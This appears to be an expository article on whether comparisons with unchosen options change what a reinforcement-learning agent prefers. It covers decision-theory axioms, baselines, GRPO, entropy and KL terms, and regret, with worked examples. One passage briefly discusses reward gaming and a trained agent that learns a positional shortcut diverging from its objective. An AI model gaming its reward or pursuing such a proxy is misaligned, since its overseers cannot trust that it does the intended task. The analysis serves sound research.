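# Unchosen alternatives in learning signals and in terminal values: how to tell whether a comparison changes what an agent prefers

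## What it means for a preference to depend on options not chosen

In decision theory, a *menu* is the set of options available to someone making a choice. A preference is *menu-independent* if the ranking of any two options stays the same whatever else is on the menu. For example, a diner who ranks soup above salad still does so after the kitchen adds a pie. If adding the pie could lead the diner to rank salad above soup, the preference is menu-dependent.

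The distinction matters in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Many reinforcement learning methods score an action by comparing it with actions the program did not take, for instance by crediting it only with the amount by which it beat the average alternative. The comparison is a *learning signal*, a number that sets how far training raises or lowers the probability of an action, and it does not affect which action is best. Using it therefore does not usually imply that the program will end up caring about what it passed up. Other methods put the unchosen options into the *terminal value*, meaning what the program's objective counts as good in itself, and there they can change the ranking of actions. A principle that covers most cases is that subtracting a quantity the program's choice cannot affect leaves every ranking unchanged,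 whereas transforming the comparison, or moving it into the reward for earlier choices, can alter the ranking.

### Menus and rankings

Suppose that options A, B and C have payoffs of 10, 8 and 1, and that a fourth option D, with a payoff of 30, may or may not be available. An agent that chooses the largest payoff picks A from {A, B, C} and D from {A, B, C, D}. Its choice changes with the menu, but its preferences do not, because it ranks the options D, A, B, C in both cases. Its preferences would be menu-dependent if it picked A from {A, B, C} but B from {A, B, C, D}, because adding D would then switch its choice from A to B even though it never chose D.

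Amartya Sen's contraction condition, which economists call condition α, rules this out. An option that an agent chooses from a large menu must also be among its choices from any smaller menu that still contains the option. Writing c(T) for the options the agent is willing to choose from menu T:

if x ∈ c(T) and x ∈ S ⊆ T, then x ∈ c(S).

The agent that picks B from four options and A from three violates condition α, because B was available both times. When ties are possible, condition α is too weak on its own. It permits an agent to accept either x or y when they are the only options, yet accept only x once z is added. Kenneth Arrow's version of the weak axiom of revealed preference rules this out. It requires that if any of the options chosen from the larger menu remain in the smaller one, the choices from the smaller menu are exactly those options. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*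 (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) sets out the axiom in modern form.

Sen did not regard every violation as a mistake. His best-known example, from *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), is a dinner guest who would like the last apple in a fruit basket but takes nothing, because taking the last one is bad manners. If there were two apples, she would take one. She therefore picks "nothing" from {nothing, apple} and "apple" from {nothing, apple, another apple}, which violates condition α even though she is not confused. Sen concluded that judging whether a pattern of choices is consistent requires looking outside the choices, to the goals, values or norms behind them. He returned to the subject in *Is the Idea of Purely Internal Consistency of Choice Bizarre?* (1996) and *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997). In the latter, he argued that preferences may depend on the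 process of choosing, including who does the choosing.

A menu can also affect a choice by giving the chooser information. In another of Sen's cases, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008) discuss alongside the apple in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, a person accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers tea or cocaine. The second offer reveals that tea would be in a house where people take cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura point out that an ordinary, stable preference can explain this behaviour if we distinguish the items on the menu from the outcomes the person cares about. The person prefers tea in a house presumed free of drugs to staying at home, and prefers staying at home to tea in a house where people take drugs.

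Bossert and Suzumura explain the apple case differently. They treat the norm as a list of forbidden pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that one may not take from it. Here the list has one entry, which forbids taking the apple when the menu is {nothing, apple}. The guest always ranks apples above nothing and applies that ranking to the options the norm allows, so the ranking does not depend on the menu. But Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on where the list comes from, and a long enough list fits any behaviour, since it can forbid everything the agent did not pick. Their account therefore explains something only when there is evidence for the norm apart from the choices, which is close to what Sen had said.

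Both replies carry over to machines. A designer could write a reward function that gives less reward for taking the last apple than for taking one of two, and an agent maximising it would behave like the guest. Its preference would be menu-dependent only if "the last apple" and "an apple" count as the same option, so the question has no definite answer until someone defines the options. In the running example, each option consists only of its payoff, so neither manners nor new information can explain a change in how A ranks against B when D appears.

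### Luce's condition for probabilities

An agent that always takes D when it can get it leaves no evidence of how it ranks A against B in D's presence. Most learning programs choose with some randomness, and their probabilities show more. The condition that suits them is the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, from his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, which Decision Science News describes as very influential. In one of its forms it is a condition on odds. For any two options a and b on a menu M,

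P(a from M) / P(b from M) = P(a from {a, b}) / P(b from {a, b}),

provided the ratio is defined. The odds of a against b ignore everything else on the menu. Economists call this *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA, though they use the same name for Arrow's condition on definite choices.

Luce proved that when every option has some chance of selection, the axiom holds exactly when each option has a fixed score and the agent picks it with probability proportional to e raised to that score. If the score is half the payoff, an agent choosing from {A, B, C} picks A about 73% of the time and B about 27%. Adding D lowers A's probability to roughly one in 22,000 and B's to roughly one in 60,000. The odds of A over B stay at about 2.7 to 1, so the axiom allows the probabilities to change a great deal.

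Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues showed that a random choice rule satisfies Luce's axiom if and only if both the options it picks with positive probability obey Arrow's condition on definite choices and shrinking the menu keeps the probabilities of the remaining options in the same proportions.

The odds condition requires more than a stable ranking. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) gives the example of ε-greedy choice, where the agent usually takes the best option and otherwise picks uniformly at random. If it picks at random a tenth of the time and A is the best option on the menu {A, B, C}, the odds of A over B are 28:1. Adding a better option, D, makes the odds even, because the agent then chooses A or B only when it picks at random. Its estimates of A's and B's worth have not changed. Pitis also gives a milder example using Thompson sampling, a method that draws a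 guess at each option's worth from the agent's current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. Adding an option of known, middling worth lowers the odds of one existing option over another from 3:1 to 2:1, so the first is still the more likely choice of the two. A change in odds is therefore weaker evidence of menu-dependent values than a reversal would be.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is not always desirable. Pitis considers a language model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. A rule that satisfies IIA and scores replies by their quality gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%, and the one reply that differs in substance gets about 9%. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, and the usual remedy is to group near-duplicates and apply IIA only within each group.

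### What a menu is worth

The value of having a menu is a separate matter from the ranking of the options on it, and people often run the two together. For an agent that takes the best option available, a menu is worth exactly what its best option is worth:

V(M) = the largest payoff on M.

If an agent values a menu as much as its best option, and values A at 10, B at 8, C at no more than 8, and D at 30, then the menu {B, C} is worth 8 to it, {A, B, C} is worth 10, and {A, B, C, D} is worth 30. The menu's value depends on its contents, but the agent values A 2 more than B in every case. Adding D raises the value of the menu from 10 to 30, and this doesn't mean that the agent now values A less.

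Menu values matter when an earlier choice decides which menu the agent will face. Suppose a left-hand door leads to A and C, and a right-hand door leads to B and C. The maximiser goes left, because the best option there is worth 10 and the best on the right is worth 8. If D is added to the right-hand room, it goes right. Its ranking of the doors has flipped, but this is still ordinary maximising, because it goes right in order to take D. A maximiser would not switch doors because the right-hand room had gained several options worth 1 that it would never take. To a maximiser, {A, B, C} is worth no more than {A} alone. An agent that gives up some reward to have B and C available, while intending to take A, values having options. An entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over several actions, can produce this preference.

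A menu also has a value for an agent that does not always take the best option, and that value can fall when options are added. An agent that picks at random gets 9 on average from {A, B} and about 6.3 from {A, B, C}. Adding C makes the menu worse for this agent but does not change how A compares with B.

### Policies, returns and values

The standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning has terms for each of these quantities. An agent finds itself in a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and moves to a new state. Its *policy*, π(a|s), is the rule giving the probability of each action a in each state s. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the sum of the rewards to come the *return*, with a discount factor γ that shrinks the later ones:

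G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The *state value* is the return the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy, and the *action value* is what it can expect if it first takes a particular action and follows the policy after that:

V(s) = E[G | start in s]  
Q(s, a) = E[G | start in s, take a first]

The actions available in a state form a menu. Q(s, a) is the value of taking one of those actions. V(s) is the average of the Q values weighted by the policy's probabilities, which is the value of the whole menu to an agent with that policy. In the example with the doors, the Q value of going left includes the V of the room on the left. Anything that raises the value of a later menu therefore affects how the agent ranks earlier actions, which is why it matters whether a comparison with unchosen options stays in the learning signal or becomes part of the reward.

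Many current methods improve a policy by gradient steps. The policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The agent tries an action, and the algorithm then changes the parameters by

θ ← θ + η · w · ∇ log π(a|s),

where η is a small step size and the gradient is the direction that makes the action just taken more probable. The weight w is the learning signal. A positive w makes the action likelier next time and a negative w makes it less likely. The simplest choice for w is the return itself. A common alternative is the advantage, the action's value minus the state's value.

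### Signal, objective and trained agent

The *objective* is the quantity that training maximises, such as the expected return. For options A, B and C, it is 10·π(A) + 8·π(B) + 1·π(C), which is highest when the agent always takes A.

Early in training, the signal can also favor options other than the best one. If the policy starts out taking the three options equally often, its average payoff is about 6.3. Both A and B pay more than that, so the first gradient steps on average make both more likely. Once A has pulled the average above B's payoff of 8, training starts to make B less likely. The change in B's probability at each stage depends on the other options and how often the agent takes them, but A is worth 2 more than B throughout. In a standard decision problem, the reward is both the agent's learning signal and its target, as de Font Reaulx observes in slides for a 2026 symposium. He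 proposes a model that separates these roles, with a hidden quantity determining what is valuable and rewards serving only as evidence about it.

The preferences a trained agent shows in its choices can also differ from the ranking its training objective gives. Suppose that during training A always appeared on the left of the screen. A network that had learned "take the left-hand option" would score perfectly on the objective, but it would take C if someone shuffled the positions and C landed on the left. The claim that a baseline or an average changes no preference is about which policies score highest on the objective. That claim can be proved, but it does not guarantee that training finds such a policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* uses "optimise" to mean running a search process such as gradient descent, which may stop short of any optimum. Even a policy that scores highest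 in training may follow a rule that ranks options differently elsewhere.

How closely trained networks adopt their training objective is disputed. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that deep reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that value reward for its own sake. In his view, rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens the computations that led it to recognise and seek out rubbish, which need not produce a desire for reward. He restricted the argument to policy-gradient methods. A reply in the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* holds that the argument fails even there because of meta-learning, in which training produces a second learning algorithm inside the network. If that can happen, the form of the outer update does not determine what the inner algorithm pursues. Neither piece reports an experiment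 that varies the available options. Testing whether adding D changes a given network's ranking of A and B requires adding D and observing what the network does.

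## How to check a training formula for menu dependence

A reader can work out whether a training objective favours menu-dependent preferences from its formula alone. The reader writes the formula out in full, marks every term that involves an action not taken, asks three questions about each marked term, and then tries the formula on small menus with one option added or altered.

### Writing out the formula

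Both the objective and the update rule need writing out, because a comparison can sit in either. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a useful example. It is a common method for training language models, which samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the others. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give its objective in full. For a group of G answers with rewards r, it is the average over the answers of

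min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ, where Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Here ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it, and the clip limits that ratio's effect. The term Dᵢ penalizes moving away from a reference policy, and β is the penalty's weight.

The mean and the standard deviation get a mark because they contain the other answers' rewards. The penalty also gets a mark, although only answer i appears in it, because it depends on the probability of answer i. Probabilities sum to 1, so that value depends on how much probability the policy gives to all other answers.

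Other terms hide unchosen actions in a similar way, as the state value V(s) does by averaging over every action. With an entropy bonus, the value of a state becomes

τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the actions and the temperature τ is the weight on the bonus. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give an equivalent formula.

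### Three questions about each term

1. Can the agent's own current action change the term?
2. Does the formula only subtract the term, or does it rescale the comparison, square it, cut it to its sign or reduce it to a worst case?
3. Does the comparison weight only the update of the current action, or does it enter the reward credited to earlier actions?

The term doesn't change what the agent prefers if the action cannot affect it, the formula only subtracts it, and it is used only in the current update. If any of these conditions fails, the term might change the agent's preferences, but the failure alone doesn't prove that it does.

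On whether the action can change the term, it helps to keep the action apart from the policy. V(s) moves as training changes the policy, but in a given state it is the same whichever action the agent draws. GRPO's group mean is less clear-cut because it includes the answer's own reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, separate the two parts:

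rᵢ − mean of the group = (G − 1)/G × (rᵢ − mean of the others).

With rewards of 10, 8 and 1, the first answer is 3.67 above the group mean and 5.5 above the mean of the other two, so the first difference is two-thirds of the second. That ratio is the same for every answer, so the choice between the two baselines affects only the size of the step.

Subtracting the mean reward of the other answers is safe only if each answer's reward depends on that answer alone. Some training schemes add a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. In a group of two, a difference between the answers raises both rewards equally, so subtracting the mean cancels the bonus. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) proves that with such rewards GRPO trains each answer to score higher than the others and penalizes it for raising their rewards. In that paper, Gao, Shi and colleagues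 trained a model to match the spread of human answers to survey questions, using two samples per question. With GRPO, the model collapsed onto the majority answer and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Crediting each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward lowered the error to 0.08.

After the subtraction, GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Vojnovic and Yun point out that in groups of two, this leaves only the sign of the comparison, +1 for the better answer and −1 for the worse. Suppose one answer always scores 5, and another scores 6 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The second averages 3.4 but wins 90% of comparisons, so a signal that keeps only the sign favours it. Vojnovic and Yun find that without the division, the reward part of GRPO agrees with that of standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximises average reward.

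A comparison that reaches earlier actions can change how strongly an agent prefers one action to another, as the two-door example shows. The left door leads to A (10) and C (1), and the right door leads to B (8) and C. Suppose a designer subtracts the plain average of each room's payoffs from the reward itself. Inside the left room, A still beats C by 9. But going left and taking A now earns 10 − 5.5 = 4.5, and going right and taking B earns 8 − 4.5 = 3.5. The agent still goes left, but the margin falls from 2 to 1.

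*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that adding a term F to the reward preserves the ordering of policies, whatever the original reward, if and only if every policy is optimal under F alone. The subtracted averages fail this test because an agent that received only them would lose 5.5 on the left and 4.5 on the right, so it would prefer the right-hand door. Potential-based shaping passes the test. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is a function of the state. Successive terms cancel, and as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, every policy's return from a given starting state changes by the same constant.

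When a KL penalty, the usual penalty for departing from a reference policy, is part of the return, it also affects the values of earlier actions. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) defines a state's value as the average action value in that state minus the KL penalty there, so the penalty lowers the value of any action that leads to the state.

### Three probes

Each probe changes the menu in a way that would not matter to an agent maximising expected reward. Comparing the optimal policies before and after the change shows whether the ranking of two other options, or an earlier choice, has changed. The altered option should be one the agent does not go on to take, because changing an earlier choice in order to take it is ordinary maximising.

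**Adding an inferior option.** To expose an objective based on worst-case regret, the added option should be poor on average but strictly best in at least one circumstance. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) includes among its axioms for such rules that adding an option that is never strictly best changes no ranking. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives as very widespread under regret-based rules, so a suitable option is often easy to find. *Maximin Safety* (2015) examines a rule that ranks options by how far they stay above the worst payoff on the menu. Exposing that rule requires an option that is strictly worst in some circumstance, so it is worth trying both kinds.

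One test is to **duplicate an option**. A second copy of A adds no value for a maximiser. With an entropy bonus at temperature 1, it raises the value of a room containing only A from 10 to about 10.69, because the sum in the formula now has two equal terms. If the other door leads to a single option with a value of 10.5, the copy reverses the ranking of the doors. With a KL penalty, the result depends on how the tester extends the reference policy to the new menu. If the two copies share A's old probability, the room's value stays the same, but if the copy takes extra probability from worse options, the value rises.

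**One check is to improve an option that is never chosen.** If C rises from 1 to 7 in the left-hand room only, a maximiser still goes left and takes A. But if the room's average is subtracted from the reward, going left now earns 10 − 8.5 = 1.5 while going right still earns 3.5, so the agent leaves the better room because of an improvement to an option it would never have taken.

### Why plain subtraction preserves rankings

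In the simplest case, each option's score is its payoff minus a common term c(M) that depends only on the menu:

score(a) − score(b) = [payoff(a) − c(M)] − [payoff(b) − c(M)] = payoff(a) − payoff(b).

*Regret* has this form. It is the best payoff available minus the payoff received, so lower regret is better. On the menu {A, B, C}, the regrets are 0, 2 and 9. Adding D, worth 30, raises them to 20, 22 and 29, and A's regret is still 2 lower than B's.

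The same holds when payoffs are uncertain. In each possible state of the world, regret is the best payoff on the menu in that state minus the option's own payoff. Averaging over states gives

expected regret of a = E[best available payoff] − E[payoff of a].

The first term on the right is the same for every option, so minimising expected regret ranks options exactly as maximising expected reward does. Halpern and Leung describe this as well known, and an example of theirs shows how it works. A robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes has fallen downstairs and broken either one or ten of them. Continuing pays 10,000 if it broke one and −10,000 if it broke ten. Going back for new cupcakes pays 0, and stopping to check pays 5,001 or −4,999. They then add a gamble paying 20,000 or −20,000. If the chance of one broken cupcake is 60%, the averages are:

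| Option | Expected payoff | Expected regret | Expected regret after adding the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Check | 1,001 | 4,999 | 10,999 |
| Go back | 0 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Gamble | 4,000 | not on the menu | 8,000 |

Adding the gamble to the menu raises the regret of each original option by 6,000, so their order doesn't change. If the options were ranked by worst-case regret instead, adding the gamble would reverse the order of "continue" and "check".

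Squaring the regret before averaging also breaks the equivalence. Suppose the menu contains a certain 10, a certain 4 and a coin flip between 10 and 1. The average squared regret is 36 for the certain 4 and 40.5 for the coin flip, so the certain 4 ranks higher. Adding a certain 30 changes these values to 676 and 620.5, so the coin flip ranks higher. Without squaring, the coin flip's expected regret is 1.5 lower than the certain 4's on both menus.

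### Limits of the principle

The principle is about which policy is optimal and about updates averaged over all the actions the agent might draw, but a single training run includes only a sample of those actions. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, ran natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps for rare actions, on two options with rewards of 1 and 0. They used a baseline of −1. Both rewards are above that baseline, so every action the agent tried became more likely, including the worse one. At three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended up on the worse option, although the baseline had not changed the expected gradient or raised that option's reward. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the state value as the baseline can ensure that natural policy gradient reaches the best policy.

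The averages must also be over the agent's current policy. Language models often learn from answers produced by an older policy, and then a baseline no longer cancels out of the expected update. Cao and colleagues show that, in a method with a KL penalty, shifting the baseline by a constant makes learning more pessimistic about answers the data covers poorly. For the class of updates they study, the optimal policy can be a fixed point only if training reweights whole sequences to match that policy, or combines a KL penalty with one particular baseline.

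Finally, the argument holds only if the payoff function stays fixed while the menu changes. A bonus for being different violates this condition, because a new answer can change the payoffs of the old ones. A reward function inferred from data may violate it too. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions can give identical action values in one environment and disagree arbitrarily about any action whose consequences differ in another. If a probe changes where an action leads, the result may therefore depend on which reward function the learning algorithm happens to return.

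### Sorting the methods

The three questions sort the main methods as follows. The answers refer to the comparison described in the first column.

| Method and comparison | Can the current action change it? | Only subtracted? | Enters the reward for earlier actions? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage: action value minus the policy's average | No | Yes | No | Preferences unchanged |
| Counterfactual baseline: average over one agent's alternatives, with its teammates' actions fixed | No | Yes | No | Preferences unchanged |
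| Difference reward: team payoff minus the payoff had one agent taken a default action | No | Yes | Not in a one-step task | Unchanged in one-step tasks |
| Counterfactual regret minimisation: accumulated regret for actions not taken in a game | No | No, it sets negative totals to zero | No | Changes learning, not payoffs |
| Average alternative subtracted from the reward | No | Yes | Yes | Can change earlier choices |
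| Potential-based shaping: change in a function of the state | Yes, through the next state | Yes | Yes, but the terms cancel | Preferences unchanged |
| Group mean subtracted | Only by a fixed factor | Yes | No | Unchanged if rewards are independent |
| Group mean subtracted, then division by the spread | Yes | No, rescaled | No | Can change the objective |
| Entropy bonus: reward for spreading probability | Yes | No, uses a logarithm | Yes | Values having options |
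| KL penalty: cost of leaving a reference policy | Yes | No, uses a logarithm | Yes, when part of the return | Value depends on the reference |
| Worst-case regret: largest shortfall from the best option | No | No, reduced to a worst case | Not in a one-step choice | Rankings can reverse |
| Penalty against inaction: distance from what doing nothing would have led to | No | Usually not | Yes | Value depends on an unchosen action |

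## Advantages and baselines: why subtracting the average changes no preference

Most policy-gradient methods subtract a *baseline* from the return before using it as a learning signal. The baseline represents how well the agent normally does, and is usually the state value V(s), which gives the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). Because V(s) averages over all the available actions, an action's advantage depends on the alternatives, and a good action can have a negative advantage when a much better one is available. But subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, so it doesn't teach the agent to value actions relative to their alternatives.

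### Why the baseline drops out

In a single choice, the objective is the average payoff, J = Σ π(a) r(a), with the sum running over the options. Only the probabilities depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient is

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a).

The agent cannot compute this sum, because it sees only the payoff of the option it takes. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, which Williams published in 1992, gets round this with the identity ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a). Substituting it gives

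∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a) = E[r(a) ∇log π(a)].

The right-hand side is an average over the agent's own draws, so the agent can estimate it by taking options and recording what they pay. If the algorithm now subtracts a baseline b from every payoff, the amount it removes from the average update is

E[b ∇log π(a)] = Σ π(a) b ∇log π(a) = b Σ ∇π(a) = b ∇(Σ π(a)) = b ∇1 = 0.

Because b is the same for every option, it factors out of the sum and multiplies the gradient of the total probability. That gradient is zero because the total probability is always 1.

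With several steps, Q(s, a) replaces the payoff, and the baseline may be any function of the state. The Stanford CS229 course notes prove this one step at a time. Given everything that has happened up to and including the current state, the baseline is a fixed number and only the next action is random, so by the argument above the baseline's average contribution to the update is zero. It remains zero after averaging over all the histories that could have led to that point. The proof doesn't require b(s) to be a good estimate of anything, so even a badly wrong baseline leaves the average update unchanged.

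### The running example

Suppose the policy has an adjustable score for each option, picks options with probability proportional to e raised to the score, and starts with equal scores. The average payoff is 6.33 on the menu {A, B, C} and 12.25 once D is available.

| Option | Payoff | Advantage without D | Advantage with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +3.67 | −2.25 |
| B | 8 | +1.67 | −4.25 |
| C | 1 | −5.33 | −11.25 |
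| D | 30 | not on the menu | +17.75 |

Adding D turns A's advantage negative, so training now makes A less likely. The gap between A and B is still 2, because the same V is subtracted from both.

A's score would fall on average even without a baseline. With this kind of policy, the average change in an option's score is the step size times π(a)(r(a) − V), whichever baseline the algorithm subtracts. An agent learning from raw payoffs would therefore lower A's score by an average of 0.56 times the step size, the same as an agent learning from advantages. With raw payoffs, each draw of A raises A's score, but the draws of B, C and D together lower it by more on average. The gradient already includes the comparison with the average, and subtracting V makes it explicit in each update.

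B's score falls by 1.06 times the step size, so A becomes more likely relative to B, while both become less likely relative to D. A may not gain on B at every step. If the policy takes A 60% of the time, D 20%, and B and C 10% each, the average payoff is 12.9. A's score then falls by 1.74 times the step size and B's by 0.49 times, because the agent tries A more often and so lowers its score more often. For a while the odds of A over B fall, with or without a baseline. Throughout, moving one percentage point of probability from B to A would raise the objective by 0.02.

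### What the baseline does for learning

A baseline mainly makes the updates less noisy. When the policy picks uniformly from {A, B, C} and learns from raw payoffs, a single draw changes A's score, in units of the step size, by 6.67 if the agent draws A, −2.67 if it draws B and −0.33 if it draws C. With the average payoff subtracted, the changes are 2.44, −0.56 and 1.78. The mean change is 1.22 in both cases, but the variance falls from 15.7 to 1.65. Adding 100 to every payoff would change no ranking, but it would raise the variance with raw payoffs to about 2,600, while the variance with the average subtracted would stay at 1.65.

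In practice, the agent has to estimate V(s), usually with a second neural network. If the signal uses the whole observed return, errors in the estimate only add noise. Many algorithms instead observe the rewards for k steps and fill in the rest with the network's estimate V̂ of the state they have reached:

r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γᵏV̂(s_{t+k}) − V̂(s_t).

The last term is a baseline. The term before it estimates future reward from a state that depends partly on the agent's action, so errors in that term bias the update. Designers sometimes accept this bias. In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) trained a small language model on reasoning puzzles and varied λ, which is 1 when the signal relies only on observed rewards. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.99988 raised the reward the model reached.

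### Baselines that depend on the action

If the baseline differs from one option to another, it no longer comes out of the sum. The term it removes from the average update is then

Σ b(a) ∇π(a) = ∇E[b(a)],

which is generally not zero. The algorithm is in effect maximising r(a) − b(a). With b(A) = 5 and a baseline of zero for the other options, A counts as paying 5, and on the menu {A, B, C} training favours B. In the extreme case, where the baseline equals each option's payoff, the signal is always zero and the agent learns nothing.

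Researchers have still wanted such baselines, because a prediction that takes the action into account can be much closer to the return and so leave less noise. One remedy is to add the missing term back:

(r(a) − b(a)) ∇log π(a) + ∇E[b(a)].

In the example, the second term restores the 5 subtracted from A. This term is easy to compute when there are only a few actions, but continuous actions usually require an approximation. Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines*, give another remedy for methods that learn a particular linear approximation to the action values. The algorithm fits the approximation to Q − b instead of Q, then adds b back before computing the update. They prove that this makes the gradient exact.

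No correction is necessary if the policy chooses the parts of an action independently. For example, a robot's policy might draw a torque for each joint separately, given the state. The update then has one part per joint, and the baseline for each joint can use the torques of all the others, because the probabilities for that joint sum to 1 whatever the other torques are. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) develops this idea, and *Off-OAB* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) extends it to learning from data that a different policy collected. By the same reasoning, the baseline for one agent in a team can depend on its teammates' actions.

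Several papers reported large gains from action-dependent baselines and attributed them to lower variance without bias. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju et al., 2018) examined this explanation by splitting the variance of the update into the parts due to which states the agent visits, which action it draws, and what happens afterwards. A baseline can reduce only the part due to the action. On a simulated humanoid, when the signal was the full return, what happened afterwards contributed much more variance than the action did under an ordinary state baseline, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped little. With a less noisy estimate of the return, a perfect one would have helped, but the learned ones did no better than learned state baselines.

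The gains were real in some cases, but Tucker and colleagues traced them to differences between the released code and the published methods. The code for Q-Prop divided the main part of the update by the standard deviation σ of the learning signal but left the correction term undivided. In their tests, this biased version beat TRPO, a standard policy-gradient method, on two simulated robots, while a version that divided both terms performed about as well as TRPO. A second method was reported to reduce variance by up to six orders of magnitude, but the comparison used a poorly fitted value function, and adding a plain state baseline reduced the variance about as much. The second method's code also fitted the baseline to the same batch of data that it then used for the update, so the baseline could depend on the actions and rewards it is supposed to be independent of.

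The mistake in the Q-Prop code changes the objective as well as the noise. The average update is the same as if the agent were trained on r(a)/σ + (1 − 1/σ)b(a), so the baseline's estimate for each action counts towards that action's payoff. With σ = 4 and baselines of 7 for A and 9 for B, A counts as 7.75 and B as 8.75, which reverses the ranking. A baseline that estimated the payoffs accurately would preserve the ranking, which may be why the error did no harm on the robots. Tucker and colleagues restrict their conclusion to the continuous control tasks they tested. They suggest that correct action-dependent baselines might help where a single action can be disastrous, such as a step off a cliff.

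### Can a baseline decide where training ends up?

The proof is about average updates, but individual training runs deviate from the average. In the two-option experiment by Chung and colleagues, a baseline below both rewards left some runs stuck on the worse option. They found the same problem with a baseline that looks ideal, so it isn't limited to absurd choices of baseline.

Chung and colleagues ran natural policy gradient on three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that took the worst option about 88% of the time and the best less than 1%. They compared the baseline that minimises the variance of the update with baselines half a unit above and below it. The two shifted baselines give the same variance as each other. All 15 plotted runs with the higher baseline reached the best option, but some runs with the lower baseline ended on the second-best, as did some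 with the minimum-variance baseline. They also prove that in a problem of this kind the minimum-variance baseline can fail with positive probability, while a baseline between the best and second-best rewards succeeds with probability 1 despite its higher variance.

In the running example, a baseline of 9 makes every update favour A, because drawing A makes A more likely and drawing B or C makes the drawn option less likely. With a baseline of 5, drawing B makes B more likely, which leads to more draws of B. If this happens often enough early on, the agent may stop trying A. Setting the baseline to 9 requires already knowing the two best payoffs, but using the state value as the baseline has a similar effect automatically. If the policy takes B 98% of the time and splits the rest between A and C, the average payoff is 7.95, so another draw of B gives a signal of only 0.05, compared with 8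 without a baseline.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* proves this for natural policy gradient. Suppose all payoffs are positive and the agent keeps drawing the same inferior option. Without a baseline, the probability of drawing anything else shrinks exponentially, and there is a positive chance that the agent never does. With the state value as the baseline, that probability shrinks no faster than 1/t after t draws. The sum of 1/t over all t is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent eventually tries something else. The paper proves that the policy then converges to the best one, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The baseline achieves this by making the updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance, which is unbounded with or without it.

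Convergence can still be slow. One simulation in that paper had 20 options with noisy rewards, the best averaging about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95. The policy started out taking the second-best option 88% of the time, and its reward stayed near 0.95 for about eight million updates before it moved to the best option. The theorem assumes that the algorithm knows the exact state values, and it covers policies with a separate score for every action in every state, not neural networks. Chung and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a multi-step problem, a small grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. With the lowest baseline they tried, the agent ended up with a policy that reached no goal.

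A baseline can therefore affect which option a run settles on, but it does not change which option ranks higher under the objective. An agent stuck on B has an average payoff of 8 and would score higher on the objective if it moved to A. With exact gradients, runs with different baselines would follow the same path. Better data also removes the problem. Chung and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient converges to the best option with any bounded baseline if a separate policy does the exploring and keeps every option likely enough, and the algorithm corrects for the difference between that policy and the one being learned. Better data would not help the agent whose baseline subtracted 5 from A without a correction, because B is the best option under the objective it is maximising.

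The menu can affect the learning path in the same way. On {A, B} the average payoff starts at 9, so the first draws of B make B less likely. If C is also on the menu, those draws make B more likely. An agent whose training stops early could therefore favour B partly because C was available. Its choices would then look menu-dependent even though its objective is not, and only further training or inspecting the formula would show the difference.

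### Leave-one-out baselines

Instead of estimating the state value with a second network, an algorithm can sample several answers to the same question and compare each with the average of the others. For K answers with rewards r₁ to r_K, the signal for answer i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards)/(K − 1).

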